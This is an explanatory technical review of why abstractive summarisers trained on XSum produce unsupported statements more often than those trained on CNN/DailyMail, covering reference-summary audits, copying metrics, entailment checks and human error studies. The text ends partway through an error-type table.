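# Unfaithful summaries in highly abstractive news datasets such as XSum: their causes and why automatic metrics miss them

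## XSum, CNN/DailyMail and the terms used to compare them

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to produce a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. *Extractive* summarisers copy phrases or whole sentences from the article. *Abstractive* summarisers generate new wording, so they can produce a fluent sentence that the article does not support. Researchers call a summary with such a sentence unfaithful.

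Much of the work on unfaithful summaries uses two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, while the summaries in CNN/DailyMail stay closer to the wording of the articles. Models trained on XSum make unsupported statements far more often than models trained on CNN/DailyMail. Researchers have disagreed about why, and about whether a program can find the errors or only a human reader can. Most of the core experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used models that are small by the standards of 2026.

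### How the two datasets came about

A summarisation dataset is a large set of documents, each with a summary that a person wrote. That human text is the *reference summary* (some papers say "gold"), and it has two uses. One is as a training target. The model receives the article and the opening words of the reference, and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next; training then raises the probability of the word that the human actually wrote. In the version that See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, used, the quantity to minimise for a reference of $T$ words is

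$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} -\log P(w_t^*),$$

where $w_t^*$ is the reference's word at position $t$. The formula has no term for whether the article supports that word. If references often give a date that is missing from the article, a model lowers its loss by learning to supply dates.

Reference summaries are also used for scoring. ROUGE, the standard score, counts the words and word sequences that a system's summary shares with the reference. This is a crude measure. See and colleagues point to a story about people smuggling for which "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a good summary but would score zero because it shares no words with the reference.

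Researchers first train many later models on large amounts of general text, then *fine-tune* them by continuing the training on a summarisation dataset's reference summaries. A *prompted* model is a general language model that is given an instruction to summarise instead of being fine-tuned.

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading comprehension test. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, the latest from April 2015. Both sites add a few bullet points of highlights to each story. The researchers blanked out a name in a bullet and had a model fill the gap from the article. In *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) put the bullets back in their original order and treated each one as a sentence, giving every story a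 summary of several sentences. Their version has 286,817 training pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53. In their experiments, they kept the codes that replaced the names of people and places. See and colleagues used the real names, and their version is the one in common use.

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a later dataset intended to make copying ineffective. It contains 226,711 archived BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each opens with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author, which a script can find because the page's code labels it. This sentence serves as the reference summary, and the rest of the article is the source text. A random split assigned 204,045 pairs to training, 11,332 to validation and 11,334 to testing.

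Their own example shows the effect of removing the introduction from the article. The introduction reports that a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal and that a man and a child died. The body starts with the location of "the incident", as if the reader already knew about it. It never uses the words "child", "killed", "aircraft" or "Portugal", but it does mention a young girl, a plane and a beach south-west of Lisbon. A reader who knows a little geography can recover everything in this case, but that need not be true in general. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019) stress in *What is this Article about?* that BBC readers see the introduction first and read it together with the article. A journalist who has given a first name or an age in the introduction has little reason to repeat it in the body.

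### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

A summary is *faithful* if everything in it appears in the article or follows from it. It is *factual* if it is true in the world, whether or not the article contains the information. A *hallucination* is a span of a summary that the article does not support. The standard division, from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), is between *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the article, and *extrinsic* hallucinations, which add material that is not in it. Neither a paraphrase nor a conclusion that the article warrants counts as a hallucination.

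An invented article makes the differences easier to see:

> Engineers found cracks in two supports of the Mill Lane footbridge in Cardiff on Monday. The council closed the bridge the same evening. Councillor Ann Reed said repairs would take 13 weeks and cost £80,000. A free bus will carry schoolchildren across the river until the repairs are finished.

Assume that the article is accurate, that no lorry ever touched the bridge, and that the bridge did in fact open in 1962.

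| Invented summary | Faithful | Factual | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in Cardiff have lost a river crossing for three months because of structural damage. | yes | yes | none |
| Councillor Ann Reed found cracks in two supports. | no | no | intrinsic |
| A Cardiff footbridge has closed after a lorry hit it. | no | no | extrinsic |
| Cardiff council has closed a footbridge that opened in 1962. | no | yes | extrinsic |

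The faithful summary uses the least of the article's wording, while the sentence about Councillor Reed consists entirely of copied words. So copying and faithfulness are different properties, even if they often go together in practice.

Intrinsic hallucinations can also be true. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting the two. A journalist who writes "President Obama" is factually correct, but by their definition has combined the article's material in a way that the article does not support. Another reader might well call that a fair inference.

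Usage varies between papers. "Factually consistent" nearly always means faithful in the sense above, as it does in *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020). *FEQA* also uses "hallucination" only for information absent from the article, and calls a conflict with the article a contradiction.

### Measuring how much a summary copies

The simplest measure of abstractiveness is the share of novel *n-grams*. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and it is novel if the same run occurs nowhere in the article. One ten-word summary of the footbridge story reads "Engineers found cracks in footbridge whose repairs would take months". Only "whose" and "months" are new, so 20% of the single words are novel. But four of the nine two-word runs are novel, as are five of the eight three-word runs (trigrams), or 63%. A single new word can make three trigrams novel, and every join between two copied pieces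 creates more. A summary can therefore have 60% or 70% novel trigrams and still copy much of its wording from the article.

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, devised two measures that take the length of the copied pieces into account. Their procedure starts at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run, beginning there, that also occurs somewhere in the article. That run is a copied fragment, and the search resumes at the word after it. If the word does not occur in the article at all, it counts as new and the search moves on by one. A single shared word is enough for a fragment, even a word like "the". With $F$ for the collection of fragments, $|f|$ for the length of a fragment and $|S|$ for the length of the summary,

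$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|^2.$$

In the footbridge summary, the fragments are "engineers found cracks in" (4 words), "footbridge" (1) and "repairs would take" (3). Coverage is (4 + 1 + 3)/10 = 0.8, so eight of the ten words come from the article. Density is (16 + 1 + 9)/10 = 2.6. The fragment lengths are squared because each word adds the length of its fragment to the sum. Density is therefore the average length of the fragment a word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. A ten-word summary copied in one piece has a coverage of 1.0 and a density of 10. If a ten-word summary has eight copied words and each is its own fragment, coverage is still 0.8 but density falls to 0.8.

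A summary's density cannot exceed its length in words, which matters when comparing these two datasets. A 23-word sentence can have a density of at most 23, while a 53-word summary copied from one continuous passage has a density of 53.

Neither coverage nor density measures faithfulness. The summary "Councillor Ann Reed found cracks in two supports" is wrong, but it consists entirely of fragments from the article, one of three words and one of five, so it has a coverage of 1.0 and a density of 4.25. Grusky and colleagues themselves say that a summary can rearrange an article's words to express ideas the article does not contain.

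### The figures for references and for models

Durmus and colleagues counted novel n-grams in the reference summaries of both test sets and in the output of several summarisers, two of which appear in the table. Pointer-Generator, which See and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a recurrent network with no general pretraining. BertSum, from 2019, is a Transformer whose encoder comes from the pretrained language model BERT.

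| Text | Novel single words | Novel two-word runs | Novel trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail references | 12% | 51% | 71% |
| XSum references | 39% | 85% | 96% |
| Pointer-Generator trained on CNN/DailyMail | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Pointer-Generator trained on XSum | 30% | 74% | 91% |
| BertSum fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail | 5% | 15% | 23% |
| BertSum fine-tuned on XSum | 29% | 76% | 91% |

Other counts of the references differ a little, probably because each team prepared the text differently, but XSum always has the larger share of novel words. Narayan and colleagues found 36% novel single words in XSum and 17% in both CNN and the Daily Mail. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, July 2026) reports 39% and 17%, based on 50 articles from each dataset.

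CNN/DailyMail, often called an extractive dataset, is extractive only in comparison with datasets such as XSum. Hermann and colleagues chose the bullets partly because they do not simply copy sentences, and See and colleagues found that the references reproduce a whole article sentence only 1.3% of the time. Copying sentences still works much better on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. Narayan and colleagues measured this with an "oracle" that selects the article sentences with the highest ROUGE against the reference, which no real system could do because it requires seeing the reference. The oracle's single-word ROUGE score was 50 on CNN and 55 on the Daily Mail, but 30 on XSum, where it could choose only one sentence.

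In the lower rows of the table, the same architecture copies almost everything after training on CNN/DailyMail and rewords almost everything after training on XSum. Among the systems that Durmus and colleagues tested on CNN/DailyMail, changing the architecture shifted the share of novel trigrams by at most 16 points. Changing the dataset shifted it by 84 points for Pointer-Generator and 68 for BertSum. They concluded that the training data affects abstractiveness more than the model does.

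Pointer-Generator allows a look at how this happens, because it has an explicit switch between copying and writing. For each word of the summary it computes

$$\text{Pr}(w) = g \cdot V(w) + (1 - g) \cdot C(w).$$

$V$ spreads probability over a fixed vocabulary and $C$ over the words of the article; $g$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on writing freely. The model sets $g$ anew at every word. In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that $g$ averaged 0.83 on the XSum test set and 0.20 on the CNN/DailyMail test set. (The two models were not perfectly matched, since the CNN/DailyMail one had an extra mechanism against repetition.) On XSum, the model copied mainly proper names and quotations. On CNN/DailyMail, 92% of the words and punctuation marks with a weight above 0.95 were sentence-final punctuation. In other words, the model copied a sentence from the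 article and wrote freely mainly to cut it off with a full stop.

The references differ by 25 points in novel trigrams and Pointer-Generator's outputs by 84, so training exaggerates the contrast. See and colleagues noticed part of the reason on CNN/DailyMail, where the weight $g$ settled at about 0.53 during training but averaged 0.17 at test time. They attributed the drop to the model receiving the previous word of the human-written summary at every step in training, but only its own previous word at test time. Once the model has started to copy a sentence, continuing to copy is presumably easiest.

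How much a model copies from the article also doesn't depend much on which dataset the article comes from. Katwe and colleagues tested a version of BART, a pretrained Transformer, that had been fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. About 97% of the words in its summaries came from the article, on both XSum and CNN/DailyMail. For PEGASUS, another pretrained Transformer, fine-tuned on XSum, the share was 68% on XSum articles and 75% on CNN/DailyMail articles. The samples are small, but the results agree with the older ones.

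### Too many differences at once

XSum and CNN/DailyMail differ in more than how much their summaries reword the source, so rewording alone may not fully explain why XSum models make more unsupported statements. It is a plausible cause, because a model that copies whole sentences has few opportunities to misstate anything.

The references also differ in content. CNN/DailyMail articles keep their opening paragraphs, where journalists tend to put the most important facts, whereas XSum removes the first sentence of each article from the source text. Annotators working for Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in about three quarters of a sample of XSum references. A model trained on these references might add unsupported material because its training targets contain it.

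XSum articles are also shorter, averaging 431 words, against 760 for CNN and 653 for the Daily Mail. An XSum summary is one sentence of about 23 words, while CNN and Daily Mail summaries have three or four sentences and 46 to 55 words. The ratio of article length to summary length is about 19 to 1 for XSum, 17 to 1 for CNN and 12 to 1 for the Daily Mail. Longer summaries have more places for errors, so an error rate per summary is not interchangeable with one per sentence. All of XSum comes from a single broadcaster with a single house style, as Narayan and colleagues acknowledge.

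Other datasets help only with the last point. Grusky and colleagues' Newsroom dataset draws on 38 publishers. Narayan and colleagues report that 96% of trigrams are novel in its most abstractive third, the same share as in XSum, so high novelty is not peculiar to the BBC. But publishers write Newsroom's summaries for search engines and social media, so they serve a different purpose from those in XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

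Counting novel n-grams also cannot show which explanation is right, because the count includes both faithful rewording and information from outside the article. In the footbridge example, "structural damage" faithfully rewords the cracks and "1962" comes from outside the article, but both count as novel. XSum's 96% is an unknown mixture of the two. Simply comparing error rates on XSum and CNN/DailyMail therefore cannot identify the cause. That would require changing the amount of rewording while keeping the information in the references fixed, or removing the unsupported information without changing the style.

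## What XSum's reference summaries say that the articles do not

The figure of about three quarters comes from a 2020 audit by Maynez and colleagues. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and showed each article and its reference to three annotators, who had practised the task in two pilot rounds. Each annotator marked every part of the reference that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They found hallucinations in 76.9% of the references. 73.1% had extrinsic hallucinations and 7.4% had intrinsic ones, so a few had both.

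A reference was included in these figures only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words. If only one or two of them objected, it went into the 23.1% that Maynez and colleagues report as faithful. The annotators mostly agreed on individual words, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

The three annotators together made 1,807 marks for extrinsic content, or about 1.2 per annotator for each reference. The average mark was seven words long, nearly a third of a 23-word sentence.

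### The missing first sentence

Most of this follows from reporters' habit of putting the most important information first. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to pick out the important sentences in 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Nearly 60% of the important information was in the first third.

The opening sentence also introduces the people, the place and the event, so later sentences can use just a surname, "the man" or "the crash". Since XSum removes the opening sentence from the article and uses it as the reference summary, any details given only in that sentence are missing from the article.

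Users of the dataset have noticed. Hugging Face's *Summaries contain information not contained in the original doc*, a discussion thread on a site that hosts a copy of XSum, includes a report on an Olympic boxing final. The reference names both boxers in full and gives their countries, the medal and the weight class. The body of the article supports only part of that:

| In the reference | In the article |
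|---|---|
| Hasanboy Dusmatov | surname and age only |
| from Uzbekistan | absent |
| Olympic gold | not stated, but he beat an Olympic finalist |
| men's light-flyweight | absent |
| a Colombian opponent | not stated in that form, but the article calls Martinez Colombia's first Olympic boxing finalist |
| Yuberjen Herney Martinez | surname and age only |

A careful reader can work out the gold medal and the Colombian opponent. No amount of care will produce "Hasanboy", "Uzbekistan" or "light-flyweight". There is nothing wrong with the sentence as journalism; it is true, and it does what an opening sentence should. (Whether a summary may contain true additions of this kind is a separate dispute.)

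*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) presents a cycling report with the same gaps as a typical case. The article refers to "the event" and to Archibald, but only the reference summary gives her first name, the discipline, the championships and the city.

Other items in the Hugging Face thread are worse, because the summary's main event is missing from the article. One article opens with a crash at a road junction and an injured man in his twenties. According to the reference summary, an unmarked police car on its way to an emergency hit a jogger. The article mentions neither a jogger nor a police car, so a summariser that kept to the article could not have written anything close to the reference.

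In one mild case, the reference summary says that a flood outside New Malden station was in south-west London. Whether readers would call this a fair inference or an addition depends on whether they know the area, and annotators have to settle many cases like it.

The user who started the thread found problems in seven of about ten random items. Another looked only at articles of under 120 words and found additions in four of the first five. These are tiny, informal samples, but the result for short articles fits the explanation, since a longer article has more room to repeat what its introduction contained. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) provides better evidence. It reports statistics for XSum before and after filtering the dataset to keep only examples where every entity in the reference (a name, date, number or similar) also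 occurs in the article. The average article length was 374 words before filtering and 483 after. The remaining references also had fewer entities to check, 1.9 on average instead of 2.7.

### Audits that include CNN/DailyMail

Maynez and colleagues looked only at XSum. Two audits from 2021 applied one procedure to both datasets.

Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, took 200 references from each dataset. Two of them independently gave every reference one of six labels, and all three then discussed the disagreements. Two of the labels were for an entity or other evidence missing from the article. The other audit is in *XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a later collection of BBC articles. Hired evaluators judged whether a reference conveyed what the article was about and, if it did, whether it contained anything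 that they could not infer from the article. Two evaluators saw each pair, and a reference counted as containing such information if either of them said it did.

| Audit | What counts | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | a word that all three annotators marked | 77% | not covered |
| Hasan and colleagues | either of two evaluators found an addition | 72% | 25% |
| Tejaswin and colleagues | agreed label of missing entity or evidence | 54% | 18% |

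In both comparisons, an XSum reference is about three times as likely as a CNN/DailyMail reference to contain something unsupported. CNN/DailyMail references are also more than twice as long, so the gap per sentence must be wider. Even so, between a sixth and a quarter of CNN/DailyMail references contain something unsupported.

The level for XSum is less certain than the ratio. With 200 references, chance could move the 54% by about seven points either way, not enough to reach 72%. The counting rules don't explain the difference either. Maynez and colleagues required unanimity, which should lower the figure, but theirs is the highest. The annotators probably had different ideas of what a reader can infer. Tejaswin and colleagues separately label references that need a "non-trivial" inference and count them as supported, but even they initially agreed on only 73% of their XSum labels. Anyone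 quoting a percentage for XSum should also give the definition used.

Hasan and colleagues also checked whether references contained anything inconsistent with their articles. They found no such cases in XSum, and found them in 1.2% of CNN/DailyMail references. Maynez and colleagues reported intrinsic hallucinations in 7.4% of XSum references, but their intrinsic category includes cases like "President Obama", which do not contradict the article. XSum's references add facts to the article but hardly ever misstate what it says. If models only imitated their training targets, one would therefore expect them to add facts freely but rarely garble the article's own.

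Kryściński and colleagues report much lower rates of noise in CNN/DailyMail, at 0.47% of the training references, 5.92% of the validation references and 4.19% of the test references. But they counted only links to other articles, placeholder text, leftover HTML and passages without information, which simple pattern searches can find. A reference with none of these problems can still contain a fact from outside the article. Conversely, Guo and colleagues print a CNN/DailyMail reference that consists only of a spoiler warning for a television programme, which is useless as a summary but hardly a false statement.

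### Heavy rewording with fewer additions

XL-Sum is a useful comparison because, like XSum, it uses BBC articles and removes a passage from the top of each one to serve as the reference. Hasan and colleagues used the paragraph in bold type, usually one or two sentences, rather than the first line, because they found that the first line of many articles held the author's name or the date of the last change. The full collection has about a million article-summary pairs in 44 languages, including about 301,000 pairs in English.

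XL-Sum's English references are nearly as reworded as XSum's. Hasan and colleagues count 94.6% novel trigrams in them, against 95.5% in XSum, and 32% novel single words, against 36%. Yet their evaluators found outside information in 37% of the English XL-Sum references, about half the rate for XSum, which suggests that a very abstractive reference need not be unfaithful. Tejaswin and colleagues' labels also support this. They found no extractive references in their XSum sample, but judged 45% to be paraphrases or inferences that the article fully supports.

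The additions in XL-Sum were also mostly minor. Across the ten languages the evaluators checked, more than 75% of the references with additions included a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym that was missing from the article. One reference had "President-elect Joe Biden" although the article never used "Joe".

It is not obvious why XL-Sum does so much better, since it removes the introduction too. Part of the reason may be that its English articles are longer, at 530 words against XSum's 430 by Guo and colleagues' count. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Guo and colleagues scored the references of all three datasets with three automatic metrics and found no significant improvement from XSum to XL-Sum. All three metrics put CNN/DailyMail far ahead, but Guo and colleagues attribute that to its low level of abstraction. If they are right, the metrics partly measure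 copying, which makes them a poor way to compare two datasets whose summaries contain very little of it. The evidence for the halved rate is therefore a single human audit.

### Counting names and numbers by program

People can read only a few hundred of XSum's more than 200,000 references. The simplest way to check them all is to extract the entities from each reference and search for them in the article.

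*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) divides XSum's training set into around 150,000 references that contain at least one entity absent from the article and around 50,000 that contain no such entity. Only 40% of the individual entities in XSum's references occur in the article, according to *Entity-based SpanCopy*. In *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), 55% of XSum's summaries contain a quantity, such as a number or date, but fewer than 16% of the test summaries contain one that also appears in the article.

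Cao and colleagues' split, at about three quarters, is very close to the human figure from Maynez and colleagues. Some of the agreement is luck, because string matching errs in both directions. It can count a word as missing when the article implies it, as with the gold medal in the boxing report. It also passes any reference whose names all appear in the article, even if the reference connects them in a way the article does not.

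When Cao and colleagues checked the method against entities they had labelled by hand, it correctly classified about 93% of them as hallucinated or not. Those entities came from summaries by BART, not from references, so the accuracy may not be exactly the same here. Since an average reference has nearly three entities, even a 7% error rate on each would misclassify a fair number of references. The 150,000 is a good rough estimate of how many references name something new, but it is not a count of unfaithful references.

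### Entailment models as auditors

A more ambitious approach is to check whether the whole article supports the reference summary. One text entails another if the second is true whenever the first is, and researchers train classifiers on labelled pairs of texts to recognise this relation.

Maynez and colleagues tried such a classifier, a version of BERT, on the 500 references that their annotators had read. It classed 33% as entailment, 47% as neutral and 20% as contradiction. The 20% figure is hard to believe, because Hasan and colleagues' evaluators found no contradictions in their XSum sample. The classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, as Maynez and colleagues point out, and a whole article is a very different input.

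Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, used a much larger model to audit the training data of XL-Sum. They started from mT5-XXL, a language model pretrained on 101 languages, and trained it further on two entailment datasets, one in English and one in 15 languages. A reference passed if the model gave a probability above 0.5 that the article entailed it. On average across the 45 languages, 41% of references passed, from 28% for Punjabi to 69% for Japanese, with English at 60%. Aharoni and colleagues write that fewer than half passed in every language except English, Japanese and Nepali, but their table also puts Indonesian, Tamil and Chinese, in both its scripts, slightly above half.

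Ten of these languages also appear in Hasan and colleagues' human audit. The two results are close in English, where the model rejected 40% of the references and the evaluators found additions in 37%. In the other nine languages the model's figure was about 20 to 36 percentage points higher than the evaluators', for example 63% against 27% in French and 55% against 25% in Arabic. Either the model makes many more mistakes outside English or the evaluators in those languages were more lenient, but the percentages do not show which. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that model errors may partly explain their low figures, because XL-Sum may differ from the data on which they had tested the model.

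Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, used a prompted model instead of a trained classifier to audit 6,370 English test pairs from XL-Sum. They left out articles of under 100 words because spot checks showed that the references for these very often added information. In one of their two methods, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote yes-or-no questions about a summary and then answered them twice, once from the summary and once from the article. A question counted towards a hallucination score if the model could answer it from the summary but answered "unknown" from the article. The references were rated less consistent with the articles than the summaries from every system tested. Those systems included GPT-3.5-Turbo itself, and Gilhuly and Shahzad note that evaluators of this kind often favour their own output. But they also included TextRank, which just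 copies two sentences from the article, and a journalist's introduction can be expected to add more than that.

### Three attempts to clean XSum

Researchers have also used automatic audits to select the XSum references that look faithful, but their counts differ by a factor of five.

The smallest selection comes from GEM, a collection of text-generation benchmarks. For *The GEM Benchmark* (2021), the organisers trained a BERT classifier on the 500 references that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had labelled, and kept only pairs that the classifier gave a probability above 0.8 of being faithful. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark that adopted the filtered version, this left 23,000 of 204,045 training pairs, or 11%. That is half the share that the human annotators had judged faithful. One likely reason is the high threshold, which also excludes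 faithful references that the classifier is unsure about.

Cao and colleagues' search for missing entities leaves about 50,000 pairs. Guo and colleagues kept 118,427, or 58%, after removing every pair that scored in the lowest quarter on any of their three metrics. Because they chose the size of the cut in advance, the percentage reflects how far the metrics agree on the worst pairs, not how many references are faithful. The same procedure kept only 54% of CNN/DailyMail, which does not show that its references are less faithful than XSum's. Guo and colleagues had no human readers check the result, which they list as a limitation.

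All three selections drop pairs without rewriting the remaining references, so they also change which articles a model is trained on. *Entity-based SpanCopy*'s filter tends to keep pairs with long articles and few names in the reference, while the average article in Guo and colleagues' selection is slightly shorter than in the full training set (405 words instead of 430). Training a summariser on such a selection therefore changes more than the number of unsupported facts in its targets.

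## What human readers found in the models' summaries

The annotators who found unsupported material in three quarters of XSum's references also read four models' summaries of the same 500 articles. Maynez and colleagues told them to ignore how good a summary was and mark only what the article did not support. The four models, all trained on XSum's references, were the Pointer-Generator, TConvS2S (a convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues published with the dataset), and two Transformers of the same size, TranS2S and BertS2S. TranS2S started training with random weights, and BertS2S started with BERT's.

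The table gives the share of summaries with a hallucination, under the same unanimity rule as for the references.

| Text | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| XSum references | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

Overall, the models were about as unfaithful as the references, but they made a different mix of errors. All four added outside material slightly less often than the journalists did, but misrepresented the article (intrinsic hallucination) more than twice as often. The difference in intrinsic hallucinations was statistically significant for every model.

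One article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. The Pointer-Generator's summary is about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name "Nigel" does not appear in the article, so this error is extrinsic. TranS2S's summary described Khan as a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but never says that he had held it.

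Imitation of the references would explain an intrinsic rate of about 7%, but the models' rate was 17% to 20%. So imitation of bad references cannot be the whole cause. Maynez and colleagues blame the models' poor grasp of the article as a whole. Their annotators also found repetition in 9% to 18% of the models' summaries and incoherence in 10% to 20%. They found no repetition in the references and incoherence in fewer than 1%, so the models can hardly have learned these faults from them.

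The references may still contribute indirectly. If training on them makes a model rely only loosely on the article, the model may also make more mistakes with what it does take from the article. These figures cannot rule that out.

The choice of model made some difference even with the same training data. Starting from BERT's weights instead of random ones lowered the share of unfaithful summaries from 79.3% to 73.1%. The share of summaries with errors doesn't show how much of each summary is wrong. The Pointer-Generator and BertS2S had extrinsic hallucinations in nearly the same share of summaries, but the passages readers marked averaged 8.5 words for the Pointer-Generator and 6.1 for BertS2S.

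### The same architecture on both datasets

Also in 2020, Durmus and colleagues had people judge summaries from five systems. The Pointer-Generator and BertSum were trained separately on each of the two datasets, while the other three systems were each trained on only one.

The researchers took 1,000 output sentences from each system, excluding any copied word for word from all or a continuous part of an article sentence. Five crowd workers judged whether each sentence made sense. The researchers then drew 200 sentences per system from those that at least four workers found meaningful, and five workers compared these with the article. The faithfulness score is the average share of workers who chose "faithful", so a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the sentences were faithful.

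| System | Trained on | "Meaningful" score | "Faithful" score | Novel trigrams in the sentences judged for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | CNN/DailyMail | 93.3 | 70.1 | 13% |
| FastRL | CNN/DailyMail | 83.1 | 68.3 | 50% |
| BottomUp | CNN/DailyMail | 85.8 | 64.2 | 42% |
| BertSum | CNN/DailyMail | 97.5 | 95.0 | 39% |
| Pointer-Generator | XSum | 65.9 | 40.3 | 97% |
| TConvS2S | XSum | 70.9 | 39.0 | 99% |
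| BertSum | XSum | 90.4 | 60.5 | 98% |

(FastRL first selects sentences from the article and then rewrites them. BottomUp first selects the words that the model may copy.)

The faithfulness score was 30 points lower for the Pointer-Generator and 34 points lower for BertSum when the models were trained on XSum rather than CNN/DailyMail. The workers judged single sentences, so the greater length of CNN/DailyMail summaries did not contribute to the difference.

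Both exclusions probably make the gap look smaller than it was. About 70% of the Pointer-Generator's sentences on CNN/DailyMail were copies of the excluded kind, and none of its XSum sentences were. If all those copies were faithful, its score over all CNN/DailyMail sentences would be about 91, not 70. The requirement that a sentence make sense removed more of the worst output on XSum, including a sentence about a judge who orders a judge to order a woman to Japan.

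Durmus and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness. The scores fit that conclusion across the two datasets, but not well within CNN/DailyMail. There, BertSum reworded much more than the Pointer-Generator and was far more faithful, while BottomUp reworded about as much as BertSum and scored 31 points lower for faithfulness. Any loss of faithfulness from rewording therefore depends heavily on the model.

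### Error rates in FRANK

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) reports a larger collection, in which crowd workers judged 2,250 summaries of 500 articles, half from CNN/DailyMail and half from XSum. The paper uses "factual" to mean faithful. Five systems produced the CNN/DailyMail summaries. The XSum summaries were reused from Maynez and colleagues' study, where four systems had produced them.

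The workers first had to pass a test on the error categories. Three of them then judged each sentence, with the rest of the summary in view. A summary counted as unfaithful if a majority found an error in at least one of its sentences.

By this count, 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries were unfaithful, even though CNN/DailyMail summaries have more sentences that could contain errors. But the two averages cover different systems, and BART, for instance, is only in the CNN/DailyMail group. The Pointer-Generator is the only architecture in both groups, so it gives the fairest comparison. Of its summaries, 96.9% were unfaithful on XSum and 26.5% on CNN/DailyMail.

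The gap is even wider per sentence. If errors fall independently on the sentences of a summary, a rate of 26.5% per summary means roughly one sentence in ten was unfaithful. Durmus and colleagues' results for the same architecture imply almost the same figure, since 30% of sentences were not copies and 30% of the votes on those sentences judged them unfaithful. The two studies agree less closely about BertSum on CNN/DailyMail, where about 10% of sentences were unfaithful in FRANK and 4% to 5% in Durmus and colleagues' study.

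The measured error rate on XSum depends a good deal on the counting rule. For the same four systems, Pagnoni and colleagues report error rates 11 to 22 points higher than Maynez and colleagues. Pagnoni and colleagues counted a sentence as an error if a majority of readers judged it to be one, while Maynez and colleagues required all readers to agree. Pagnoni and colleagues also counted sentences too ungrammatical to understand as errors.

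Tang, Goyal and colleagues merged nine annotated collections in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) and found 98 summaries that one of these two studies had labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. They settled those cases by hand. However, the counting rule does not explain the contrast between the datasets, because Pagnoni and colleagues applied the same rule to both.

Judging each sentence separately also avoids a problem that *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) describes. Annotators who give a single label to a summary of several sentences may label it faithful because most of it is right. That would make CNN/DailyMail summaries seem more faithful than they are, but would not affect XSum's one-sentence summaries.

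Zhang and colleagues had five language models rate each sentence of summaries that people had judged faithful. In their CNN/DailyMail benchmark, all five models rated the same sentence unfaithful in only 2% of these summaries. An annotator checked 13 of these sentences and found 10 unfaithful. Requiring all five models to agree misses some errors, but a bias of this size in the human judgments could not explain a gap of 50 or 70 points.

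### Which errors dominate where

Pagnoni and colleagues wanted to know whether a sentence contained an error and, if so, what kind. Their typology has seven categories, illustrated here with invented sentences about the Cardiff footbridge.

| Category | What is wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | the action or relation | The council reopened the bridge on Monday evening. |
| Entity | who or what is involved, or its attributes | Councillor Ann Reed found cracks in two supports. |
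| Circumstance | time, place, manner or similar | The council closed the bridge on Tuesday. |
| Coreference | a pronoun or other reference with a wrong or missing antecedent | She said repairs would take 13 weeks. |
| Discourse link | the connection between statements | The council closed the bridge because a free bus was running. |
| Out-of-article | information that the article does not contain | A lorry hit the bridge. |
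| Grammatical | the sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | The bridge cracks council found closed. |

The next table shows the share of summaries with any error and, among those, the share with each main type of error. The shares by type can add up to more than 100% because a summary may contain more than one type of error.

| System | Unfaithful | Entity | Out-of-article | Circumstance | Predicate | Coreference | Grammatical |
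|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | | | | |
| Seq2Seq | 74.8% | 46% | 14% | 13% | 11% | 15% | 24% |
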